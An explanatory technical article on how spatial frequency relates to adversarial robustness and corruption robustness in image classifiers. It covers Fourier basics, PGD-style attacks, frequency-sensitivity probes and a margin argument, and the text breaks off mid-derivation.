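# Low-frequency image features and adversarial robustness

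## Spatial frequency, adversarial perturbations and image corruptions

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers have two weaknesses that people share to a much smaller degree. An attacker can often make the network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Accuracy also drops under damage that isn't designed to mislead, such as noise, blur or fog. Adversarial robustness is resistance to the attacker's changes. Many networks that have it depend more than ordinary ones on low spatial frequencies, which carry the coarse layout of light and dark, and less on high ones, which carry fine detail. Researchers disagree about whether this dependence causes the robustness or only accompanies it. The answer matters in practice because blurring a picture takes very little computation, while the training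 methods that reliably produce robust networks take a lot.

Most of the experiments use one of two labelled photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and networks usually receive its images at 224 × 224 pixels.

### Images as sums of gratings

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. The simplest pattern with a single spatial frequency is a grating: parallel light and dark stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. Every digital image is an exact sum of gratings, and the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds them. For a square image N pixels wide with brightness I(x, y), it computes

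F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) · exp(−2πi(ux + vy)/N)

Here, u and v are the numbers of cycles a grating completes across the width and height of the image. The grating's overall frequency is √(u² + v²), and the ratio of u to v sets the tilt of its stripes. Each F(u, v) is a complex number. Its magnitude, the amplitude, gives the contrast of the stripes, and its angle, the phase, gives their position. F(0, 0) is the total brightness. A colour image has three such transforms, one per channel. The inverse transform recovers the image without loss.

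Phase carries much of what people recognise in an image. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, illustrate this with two pictures. One is random noise whose amplitudes fall off with frequency as they do in a photograph, and it contains no edges or contours. The other is a photograph after whitening, which evens out the amplitudes but leaves the phases unchanged, and its lines and edges are still clearly visible. Edges depend on phase because they form where gratings of many frequencies line up. Many robustness studies report only the energy (squared amplitude) in each frequency band, so they leave out this phase information.

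A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and weakens or removes the high ones, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The simplest kind takes the image's Fourier transform, sets the unwanted coefficients to zero and transforms back. Papers draw the dividing line differently, so "low frequency" means little without the cut-off and the image size. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, keep a centred square of the spectrum. A square 15 coefficients wide on CIFAR-10 passes up to 7 cycles per image along each axis, and one 45 wide on ImageNet passes up to 22. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, use a disc with an adjustable radius. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) mostly uses octaves, which are bands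 whose upper limit is twice the lower one: 3.5 to 7 cycles per image, 7 to 14, and so on up to 112.

### Units, and what a blur removes

Cycles per image divided by the image's width in pixels gives cycles per pixel. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold alternates light and dark from one pixel to the next, which is 0.5 cycles per pixel. This is the Nyquist limit, and it equals 16 cycles per image for an image 32 pixels wide and 112 for one 224 pixels wide.

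Gaussian blur, the most common gentle low-pass filter, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights that follow a bell curve of width σ (sigma) pixels. The Fourier transform of a bell curve is another bell curve, and averaging of this kind multiplies transforms together. The blur therefore leaves every phase alone and multiplies the amplitude at frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by

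exp(−2π²σ²f²)

Setting this factor to one half gives f ≈ 0.187/σ. With σ = 1.5 pixels, the amplitude halves at f = 0.125 cycles per pixel, the frequency of a grating that repeats every eight pixels.

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Share of amplitude left at σ = 1.5 | Cycles per image at 32 pixels | Cycles per image at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 84% | 2 | 14 |
| 0.125 | 50% | 4 | 28 |
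| 0.25 | 6% | 8 | 56 |
| 0.5 | about 0.002% | 16 | 112 |

Eight pixels are a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but one twenty-eighth of the width of an ImageNet image. A blur with σ = 1.5 pixels can therefore erase the legs of a CIFAR-10 horse but only soften the coat of an ImageNet one. Removing the equivalent content from a 224-pixel image would take a σ seven times as large, or 10.5 pixels. Results for a given σ do not carry over from one dataset to the other without this conversion.

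### Why low frequencies dominate natural images

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so low spatial frequencies have greater amplitude than high ones. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured this in photographs of six scenes in England and Greece, none with buildings or roads. He found that amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency, and power, the square of amplitude, roughly as 1/f². He expected exceptions, such as a field of grass and the night sky.

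If power falls as 1/f², each octave of spatial frequency holds equal energy, although the top octave contains four times as many gratings as the one below. The gratings near frequency f lie on a ring in the (u, v) plane, so their number grows in proportion to f. Multiplying that number by the power of each grating gives a total proportional to 1/f, and the integral of 1/f from any frequency to its double is always the same. On an exact 1/f² law, and ignoring mean brightness, half the energy of a 224-pixel image between 1 and 112 cycles per image lies below about 10.6 cycles per image, in fewer than 1% of the gratings. For a 32-pixel image, the halfway point is 4 cycles per image, the same frequency at which the blur in the table halves the amplitude.

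The reason for the power law is less settled. Field pointed out that it would be expected if images had the same statistics at every viewing distance. Others have pointed to edges, since a single sharp edge has a 1/f² power spectrum. Simoncelli and Olshausen report a third view, that the sizes and distances of objects set the fall-off. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, explain a model of this kind by the physicist Daniel Ruderman. In it, cardboard shapes of many sizes, each a random shade of grey, are dropped on the ground so that later ones partly cover earlier ones. Brightness is constant within a shape and jumps at its border. If the visible shapes have a suitable spread of sizes, the picture has the same mix of smooth patches and jumps at every magnification. In woodland photographs that Ruderman took with William Bialek, power fell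 as 1/f^1.81. Reducing every pixel to black or white changed the exponent only slightly, to 1.80. The power law therefore seems to depend on how objects fill a scene, and very little on the exact brightness values.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to find them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that makes a network misclassify it. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as where the training data came from, and a black-box attacker can at most see the network's predictions. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make.

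The size of a perturbation is usually measured by its L2 or L∞ (L-infinity) norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. A common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values change by up to 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If all of them change by that much, the L2 norm is about 1.7. On a 224×224-pixel image, the same L∞ budget allows an L2 norm of about 12.2, so budgets are not interchangeable across norms or image sizes.

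The L2 norm also has a direct link to frequency that the L∞ norm lacks. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of squared pixel changes equals, up to a constant, the sum of squared Fourier amplitudes. A change of a given amplitude therefore adds the same amount to the squared L2 norm at every frequency, and researchers can calculate exactly what share of a perturbation's energy lies in each band.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made central to robustness research with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The gradient of the loss (the network's training error) with respect to the input shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. In the procedure described in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024), each iteration moves every pixel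 by a fixed step size in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, then projects the result back into the allowed set. Under an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel's change to at most ε. The attack repeats this for a chosen number of iterations, often between ten and a hundred.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Testing with PGD can only overestimate it, because a better attack might succeed where PGD fails. A poorly chosen step size or uninformative gradients can make a weak defence look strong. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to address this problem. It runs two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified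 only if all four attacks fail. Some studies report robust accuracy at one budget, while others, such as *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, report it over a range of budgets. A different approach, which Xiong and colleagues call radius-based, measures the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify each image.

At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm such as PGD searches for perturbations that raise the current network's loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Formally, training minimises over the weights the loss that the attack maximises over the perturbation. The worst perturbation shifts whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this procedure works. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* cites Danskin's theorem in support, which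 implies that for smooth networks the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Adversarial training takes more computing time than standard training, since a ten-step attack adds ten passes through the network to every update.

### Common corruptions

Common corruptions are standard degradations that nobody has aimed at a particular network. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich assembled the usual benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, by applying them to ordinary test images. The version of CIFAR-10-C that Yin and colleagues used has 15 types at five levels of severity:

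- three kinds of noise (speckle, shot and impulse)
- five kinds of blur (defocus, Gaussian, glass, motion and zoom)
- snow, fog and changed brightness
- lost contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

A normally trained network in their study classified 96% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 77% of corrupted ones on average. Its accuracy was 54% under impulse noise and 95% under brightness changes. Researchers usually summarize performance on corrupted images with mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each corruption type by a baseline network's error and averages the ratios as percentages. The baseline scores 100, and lower scores are better.

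The Fourier transform of the difference between a corrupted image and the clean original shows which spatial frequencies the corruption changes. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all gratings, and because most gratings are fine, it is a high-frequency corruption compared with a natural image. Blur barely changes the coarse gratings, so its effect is also concentrated towards high frequencies. Reducing contrast subtracts a fixed fraction of the image's own variation, so the change has the natural 1/f slope and is concentrated at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that fog is also concentrated there. A network that relies on coarse structure should therefore be more robust to some corruptions than to others.

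### Two meanings of "spectral bias"

Research on neural networks also uses the word "frequency" to describe the classifier itself. A classifier is a function from pixel values to scores, so it has its own Fourier transform over the space of all possible inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call frequency in this sense "response frequency" and warn readers not to confuse it with image frequency. Response frequency describes how the score changes as the pixel values change, whereas image frequency describes how brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has a two-dimensional spectrum, while a classifier that takes such images as input has a 784-dimensional one.

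Spectral bias, in the strict sense, concerns response frequency. Networks tend to fit slowly varying functions first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves of one variable, with frequencies from 5 to 50. It learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. Part of their explanation is that changing the weights has less effect on the high-frequency part of the function, so each training step corrects errors there only a little. Xu and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They averaged the labels of nearby images to get a smooth part of the target and treated the rest as the high-frequency part. The networks again fit the smooth part sooner. The strict sense is still used, for instance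 in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026).

Other papers use "spectral bias" to refer to the image frequencies that a network favours. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) uses it to mean that CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, relies heavily on middle and high image frequencies. In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) use the similar term "frequency bias" for nearly the opposite observation, that convolutional networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. Li and colleagues distinguish image frequency from response frequency but then place both under a single "Frequency Principle", which can again confuse the two. "Low-frequency reliance" is a clearer name for dependence on the coarse part of the input.

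The order in which a network fits functions does not determine which image frequencies it uses. Consider a score of the form sin(2πκ⟨x, g⟩), where g is a grating and ⟨x, g⟩ measures how much of that grating the picture x contains. κ sets the response frequency and g sets the image frequency, so the two can vary independently. A classifier that adds up how much of the finest checkerboard a picture contains is linear, which is about as smooth as a function can be without being constant. Spectral bias would not stop a network from learning this classifier early, even though it depends entirely on the highest image frequency. Conversely, a score that oscillates as a picture gets brighter has a high response frequency but uses only the mean brightness, which is image frequency zero.

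In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found that the order in which networks learned frequencies depended more on how well those frequencies separated the classes than on whether they were low. They divided the spectrum of 32-pixel images into four bands and built four artificial datasets. In each dataset, one of the four classes contained frequencies from only one band, and that band differed between datasets. Networks learned that class first in all four datasets, even when it contained only the highest band. Among ten ImageNet classes, zebras, which have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, were among those the networks learned to recognize fastest.

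In ordinary photographs, image frequency is still related to how easily networks learn. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) added a sinusoidal disturbance to the CIFAR-10 labels that depended on how much of a chosen grating each image contained. Networks fitted the disturbance most readily when the grating had a low, but not zero, image frequency. The paper gives three possible causes without choosing among them. Natural images vary more along those directions and so provide more training examples there, their high-frequency components are small, and convolutional architectures may have their own bias. The first two are properties of photographs and would not hold for a dataset with a different spectrum.

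The distinction matters because response frequency directly affects robustness. As Xu and colleagues note, a function with strong high response frequencies can change its output a great deal after a tiny change of input, such as an adversarial perturbation. Reliance on low-frequency image features does not guarantee robustness, since a network can depend on the coarse layout alone and still change its prediction abruptly when that layout shifts slightly.

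## How to measure which frequencies a network uses

Researchers cannot tell how much a network relies on low frequencies by inspecting its weights, so they either change the input in a controlled way and observe the predictions, or calculate how the output would respond to small input changes. They commonly use six probes, which do not all measure the same thing.

| Probe | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
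|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier heat map | Images plus one grating of fixed size | Error rate for each grating | Predictions |
| Critical-band masking | Images plus noise in one band | Noise each band tolerates | Predictions |
| Hybrid images | Low frequencies of one picture, high frequencies of another | Reversal frequency | Predictions |
| Input gradient | Unaltered images | Share of gradient power at each frequency | Gradients |
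| Perturbation spectrum | Images and an attack | Half-power frequency | Usually gradients |
| Band-limited attack | Images and an attack confined to one band | Accuracy under attack in each band | Gradients |

### Fourier heat maps

For each pair of frequencies (i, j), Yin and colleagues build a grating U(i, j) with an L2 norm of 1 and add a multiple of it to a test image X:

X′ = X + r · v · U(i, j)

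Here, v sets the norm of the perturbation and r is randomly +1 or −1. Each colour channel gets its own perturbation. The network classifies the altered images, and its error rate fills one cell of a map whose centre is frequency zero. The CIFAR-10 map uses v = 4 and 1,000 test images. The ImageNet map uses v = 15.7 and the whole validation set, but covers only the 63 × 63 lowest frequencies. A norm of 4 is more than twice the largest norm possible under the usual 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, and the grating is not optimised for the image. The map therefore shows average error under a fairly large change, not robust accuracy.

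Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, developed a similar probe at about the same time. They limit the grating's L∞ norm to 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and 20/255 on ImageNet, and record the fool ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Their maps put the highest frequencies at the centre, so a reader has to swap the centre and edges of one kind of map to compare it with the other. The difference in norm matters less because the peak of a sine wave is √2 times its root-mean-square value at almost every frequency.

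Tsuzuku and Sato also give a reason for using gratings. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so it turns a grating into another grating of the same frequency. They prove that, for a stack of convolutions with wrap-around image edges and no nonlinearities or downsampling, the input changes with the largest effect can be single gratings. Real networks behaved similarly. On CIFAR-10, one well-chosen grating changed 72% of the predictions of VGG, a standard convolutional network, while random noise under the same L∞ bound changed 7%. Altering a single pixel, even by the full brightness range, changed almost no predictions.

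Downsampling makes a network's responses to gratings harder to interpret. A layer with stride 2 computes its output only at every second pixel, and on that coarser grid some fine gratings look the same as coarse ones. In a 32-pixel-wide image, for example, a grating with 13 cycles becomes indistinguishable from one with 3. Later layers may then respond to a high-frequency grating because downsampling has turned it into a low-frequency one.

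A perturbation of fixed norm is also much larger relative to the image at high frequencies than at low ones. If the power of each grating in a photograph falls as 1/f², a grating added at 16 cycles per image has 256 times as much energy, relative to what was already there at that frequency, as one added at 1 cycle. A network can look fragile at high frequencies partly for this reason.

The heat map keeps detail that a one-number summary loses. *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) compared networks adversarially trained under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms and found that each had different weak regions.

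### Critical-band masking

Critical-band masking comes from research on hearing, and vision scientists later used it to study how people read letters. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues used it to test how well people and networks recognise the same ImageNet photographs, sorted into 16 broad categories. They converted each photograph to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 20% so that they could add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white. They then added Gaussian noise filtered into one of seven octave-wide bands, at one of four strengths.

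For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. A low threshold means high sensitivity to noise in that band. They scored the thresholds from 0 (above the strongest noise) to 4 (the weakest noise) and fitted a bell curve to the scores across the bands. The position of the curve's peak gives the channel's centre frequency, and the peak's height gives the peak sensitivity. The curve's width at half height, 2σ√(ln 4) octaves for standard deviation σ, gives the bandwidth. The human channel was about one octave wide.

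The noise has the same power in every band. Natural images have roughly equal energy per octave, so the ratio of noise to image is also about equal across bands, which avoids the main distortion of the heat map. However, the fitted bandwidth can grow just because a network becomes more sensitive to noise overall. Each step on the scale halves the noise, so a network that tolerates half as much noise in every band moves up one step everywhere. Steps of 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 become 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, and the channel's width at half height grows from about three octaves to four, even though the network's relative sensitivity to the bands hasn't changed.

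The grey, low-contrast pictures are also unlike the images most networks were trained on. When Subramanian and colleagues left out the usual rescaling of pixel values, only 20 of their 76 networks reached 50% accuracy even without noise, and the threshold can't be measured for a network that starts below 50%.

### The Fourier transform of the input gradient

PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, show that its Fourier transform gives the effect of a very small change to each Fourier coefficient. Write the image as x = F⁻¹x̂, where x̂ holds its Fourier coefficients and F is the transform, scaled so that it preserves length. The chain rule multiplies the pixel gradient by the conjugate transpose of F⁻¹, and for a length-preserving transform this is F itself. So

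gradient with respect to x̂ = F(gradient with respect to x)

They average the gradient over the three colour channels, take its Fourier transform and square the amplitudes. They then add up the power in each ring one cycle per image wide, excluding frequency zero, and divide by the total. The resulting profile, averaged over 1,000 validation images, shows the share of the network's sensitivity in each ring.

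Dividing by the total removes information about the gradient's size. A network that barely reacts to small changes can have the same profile as one that reacts strongly to them, so the profile alone cannot show how robust a network is. Averaging the gradient across colour channels before the transform also hides some sensitivity. For example, if the loss rises when a pixel gets redder and falls equally when it gets greener, the two gradients cancel.

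Some high-frequency power in gradients comes from the architecture. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, applied with stride 2 to a blank 16 × 16 image. The filter's positions do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, and the gradient of the summed output repeats the filter across the image. Apart from its average, all the power in this pattern is at the highest frequencies the grid can hold along one or both axes. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces a similar effect to max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window and so sends the gradient back to one pixel per window. Networks with average-pooling had less high-frequency power in their gradients. In both cases the output would change if those pixels did, but this sensitivity need not reflect anything the network has learned about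 objects.

### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

An attack that follows the gradient should put its energy into the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) hypothesizes that white-box attacks in general do this. It must be true of a single gradient step under an L2 budget, because the perturbation is a multiple of the gradient and so has the same spectrum. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the perturbations made by full attacks also closely matched their gradient profiles.

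To measure the spectrum, a researcher attacks many images, subtracts each original from its altered version and takes the Fourier transform of the difference. The squared amplitudes, added up by frequency and divided by their total, give the share of energy at each frequency. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) summarize the spectrum by its half-power frequency, below which half the energy lies. White noise has a half-power frequency of √(0.5/π) ≈ 0.40 cycles per pixel, because its energy is spread evenly over a square of frequencies one cycle per pixel on each side, and a circle of that radius covers half the square. A 32-pixel photograph with a 1/f² spectrum has a half-power frequency of 0.125. For an ordinary network that Li and colleagues trained on grey CIFAR-10 images, the half-power frequency was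 0.442, so the perturbations that fooled it were somewhat finer than white noise.

The spectrum of an adversarial perturbation depends on the attack as well as the network, which is why Yin and colleagues say that the statistics of such perturbations are not well defined. The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image's compressed code in a generative model and then decodes the result, which concentrates the perturbation near frequency zero. Attacks that follow gradients in pixel space kept much more high-frequency energy. The spectrum seems more stable among pixel-space attacks. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports very similar profiles from PGD at budgets of 3/255, 4/255 and 5/255, from PGD under the L2 norm, and from the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Comparisons between networks are therefore fairly reliable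 if every network faces the same gradient attack, but not if the attacks differ in kind.

L∞ attacks add a distortion because they use only the sign of the gradient. Taking the sign of a sine wave turns it into a square wave:

sign(sin t) = (4/π)(sin t + ⅓ sin 3t + ⅕ sin 5t + …)

The original frequency keeps 8/π², or 81%, of the power, and the remaining 19% moves to higher odd multiples of that frequency (3×, 5×, 7× and so on). Any of these that exceed the Nyquist limit fold back to lower frequencies. A perturbation can therefore contain energy at frequencies where the gradient had none.

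The result also depends on which perturbations a study keeps. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* used a fixed perturbation budget and kept only attacks that overturned a correct prediction. For a robust network, that leaves the images that were easiest to attack. Li and colleagues ran several attacks on each of 1,000 images and kept the smallest perturbation that worked, so their measurement also includes images that are hard to attack. The way a researcher combines frequencies matters too. White noise gives a flat line if the researcher averages the power around each ring, and a rising line if the researcher adds it up, because larger rings contain more gratings.

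A change in the spectrum of adversarial perturbations may also have little to do with robustness. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that larger filters, or architectures without convolutions, made perturbations much less high-frequency but left the networks about as easy to attack.

### Why a blur layer lowers the half-power frequency

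Some defences put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network. Let H be the matrix that blurs an image x, and let f be the network that receives the blurred image z = Hx. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker sees is

∇ₓ f(Hx) = Hᵀ ∇_z f(z)

A Gaussian kernel is symmetric, so Hᵀ is the same blur as H, except at the image's edges. The attacker's gradient is therefore a blurred copy of the gradient of f. The blur multiplies power at s cycles per pixel by exp(−4π²σ²s²), the square of its amplitude factor, where σ is the blur's width in pixels. The power factor shrinks as frequency rises and does not depend on what f has learned. For any given spectrum, the blur lowers the frequency below which half the energy lies.

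If the gradient of f is as flat as white noise, the share of the blurred gradient's power below frequency s is about 1 − exp(−4π²σ²s²). Setting this to one half gives

s = √(ln 2)/(2πσ) ≈ 0.133/σ

With σ = 1.5 pixels, the half-power frequency is about 0.09 cycles per pixel, compared with 0.40 without the blur. This calculation doesn't involve training, so the drop would be the same for an untrained network whose gradient has a flat spectrum. The drop would be smaller for an L∞ attack, which takes the sign after the blur and so restores some high-frequency energy.

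A network could in principle cancel the effect of the blur by amplifying the frequencies it weakens. Krishnamachari and colleagues make this point about a related method, which smooths the filters inside a network. Full compensation is implausible, however, because cancelling a blur with σ = 1.5 would require the network to amplify gratings at 0.25 cycles per pixel about 16 times and those at the Nyquist limit about 66,000 times.

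Li and colleagues plot the half-power frequencies of robust models against the size of the smallest successful perturbation. Their models include one with exactly this blur and another that keeps only the first 512 principal components of the training images, the patterns along which those images vary most. In photographs these are mostly low-frequency. Keeping only these components is a projection, so the attacker's gradient has no component outside them, whatever f has learned. Both classifiers are less sensitive to fine changes, but their low half-power frequencies follow from the design and are not evidence that robust networks learn to prefer coarse features. Measuring ∇_z f, the gradient at the blurred image, would show what the network behind the blur had learned. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* raises the related concern that a fixed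 filter changes the gradients used in both training and white-box attacks, which makes its benefits hard to interpret.

### Attacks confined to a band

A band-limited attack lets the attacker optimise the perturbation but restricts its frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, call their version DCT-PGD. It uses the discrete cosine transform D, a relative of the Fourier transform that builds images from cosines alone. At each iteration, the attack transforms the loss gradient ∇L, multiplies it by a mask M that is 1 at the permitted frequencies and 0 elsewhere, and transforms back:

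g = D⁻¹(D(∇L) ⊙ M)

Here, ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Under an L2 budget, the attack takes a step of length α along g, and under an L∞ budget, it takes PGD's usual sign step with g in place of the gradient. Maiya and colleagues number the frequencies from 0 (coarsest) to 63 (finest) and attack one frequency or one group at a time. Lower accuracy under an attack means the network is more vulnerable at the attacked frequencies.

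The sign step matters more here than in the previous probe because the attack is meant to stay inside a band. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their L∞ perturbations, unlike their L2 ones, leave the band. They kept the sign step to remain compatible with AutoAttack. An apparently low-frequency L∞ attack may therefore succeed partly because of high frequencies. Filtering the perturbation again after the sign step removes the leaked energy but can break the budget. For example, the main sine wave in a square wave of height ε has an amplitude of 4ε/π, about 1.27ε, and clipping it back to ε creates new high frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) projects the perturbation into the target band at every iteration and also plots the energy of the finished perturbations by frequency, which shows how well the confinement worked.

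A high-frequency band contains more gratings than a low-frequency band of the same width, so it gives an attacker more combinations to search.

### Hybrid images

Hybrid images make two frequency ranges compete. Li and colleagues take two pictures from different classes and choose a mixing frequency f_mix. The mask M(u, v) equals 1 where √(u² + v²) ≤ f_mix and 0 elsewhere. If F_low and F_high are the Fourier transforms of the two pictures, the transform of the hybrid is

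F_hybrid = M ⊙ F_low + (1 − M) ⊙ F_high

One test combines the frequencies of one picture below a cutoff, f_mix, with the frequencies of a second picture above it, and uses the inverse transform to turn the result into an image. When f_mix is very low, nearly everything comes from the second picture, and the network usually predicts that picture's class. As f_mix rises, the first picture takes over. The reversal frequency is the value of f_mix at which the network is equally likely to predict either class. A lower reversal frequency means that the network needs less of the first picture's spectrum to predict its class. The measurement is very repeatable, with the reversal frequency of an ordinary network varying by about 0.001 around a mean of 0.528 across four random pairings of the images.

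This probe needs no gradients, so pooling artefacts and the choice of attack cannot affect it. But it only shows which cue the network follows when two conflict, and in ordinary photographs the coarse and fine parts agree. A low reversal frequency can mean that a network uses coarse structure well or fine detail badly. The mask's sharp edge also creates ripples around objects, which ordinary photographs do not have. Near the reversal point, a network may often predict a third class, and the equal probabilities of the other two would not show this.

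### Frequency scales

Li and colleagues use two frequency scales in the same paper. They divide perturbation frequencies by the sampling frequency, which gives cycles per pixel, and mixing frequencies by the Nyquist limit, which is half the sampling frequency. Their ordinary network's reversal frequency is lower than its half-power frequency, although the reported values are 0.528 and 0.442 respectively. On a 32-pixel image, 0.528 of the Nyquist limit is 8.4 cycles per image, and 0.442 of the sampling frequency is 14.1.

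Diagonal gratings cause another mismatch. The Nyquist limit of 0.5 cycles per pixel applies along each axis, so the frequency √(u² + v²) can reach 0.71 in the corners of the spectrum. About 21% of all gratings lie in these corners, where the frequency exceeds 0.5. Krishnamachari and colleagues define one total that includes the corners and one that excludes them, and shares calculated from the two are not interchangeable.

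### Sensitivity and useful reliance

Gradients, perturbation spectra and heat maps measure sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when a frequency band changes. A network can be sensitive to a band without needing the information there to classify correctly. Suppose a linear classifier's score is the sum of wₖxₖ, where xₖ is the amount of grating k in the image and wₖ is its weight. The score's sensitivity to grating k is |wₖ|. If gratings vary independently, grating k contributes wₖ² times the variance of xₖ to the variance of the scores. With equal weights at 1 and 16 cycles per image, the classifier is equally sensitive to both gratings, but on images whose power falls as 1/f², the finer one contributes only 1/256 as much variance. An attacker can shift the score just as much by changing the finer grating as by changing the coarser one by the same amount, even though removing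 the finer grating from every image would barely change the predictions.

Removing a frequency band is the more direct test of whether a network relies on it. Maiya and colleagues calculate an occlusion score, the change in a network's score for a class when one frequency is removed from the image. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared contrast sensitivity with the effect of removing bands in two models that process images and text. Each model lost the most accuracy without the band where its contrast sensitivity peaked, so the band a network is most sensitive to can also be the one it relies on most. The two need not always match, since Subramanian and colleagues note that masking a band with noise and filtering it out give different results in people.

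Removing a frequency band also makes a picture unfamiliar, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) makes a gentler change, altering one band by interpolation while leaving the others intact, and reports the low band's share of the total sensitivity. Yin and colleagues also trained new networks on filtered images. This avoids the unfamiliarity, but it measures how much information about the classes a band contains, and a network trained on complete images may leave much of that information unused.

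## Why high-frequency features can make a classifier fragile

Sensitivity to fine detail is a weakness if an attacker can change the predicted class with a smaller change to fine detail than to coarse layout. Some researchers think this may be because the fine differences between classes in photographs are useful but very small. Others think the small filters of convolutional networks may steer training towards fine detail.

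### The margin argument

The margin of an image is its distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Fine detail in photographs has low contrast, so classes that differ in this detail may lie close together. A classifier that relies on such a difference will have small margins.

The following example uses invented numbers as an illustration. Reduce each image to two independent features, x_L for its low frequencies and x_H for its high ones, and let the class y be +1 or −1. Within each class, both features follow a Gaussian distribution:

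- x_L has mean y and standard deviation 0.5
- x_H has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05

Both means lie two standard deviations from zero, so either feature alone classifies Φ(2) = 97.7% of images correctly, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The two features are equally informative, but the high-frequency one is ten times smaller.

For a Gaussian feature x with class means ±μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the classes is 2μx/σ². These logarithms add up when the features are independent, so the most accurate classifier weights each feature in proportion to μ/σ². That gives 1/0.25 = 4 for the low band and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for the high band:

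s = 4x_L + 40x_H

In class +1, the score s has mean 4 + 4 = 8 and variance 4² · 0.5² + 40² · 0.05² = 8. The score is positive with probability Φ(8/√8), so the classifier is 99.8% accurate.

An attacker lowers a linear score fastest by moving directly against the weight vector w. With an L2 budget of ε, the score can fall by at most ε‖w‖, and so

robust accuracy = Φ((w · μ − ε‖w‖) / √(Σₖ wₖ²σₖ²))

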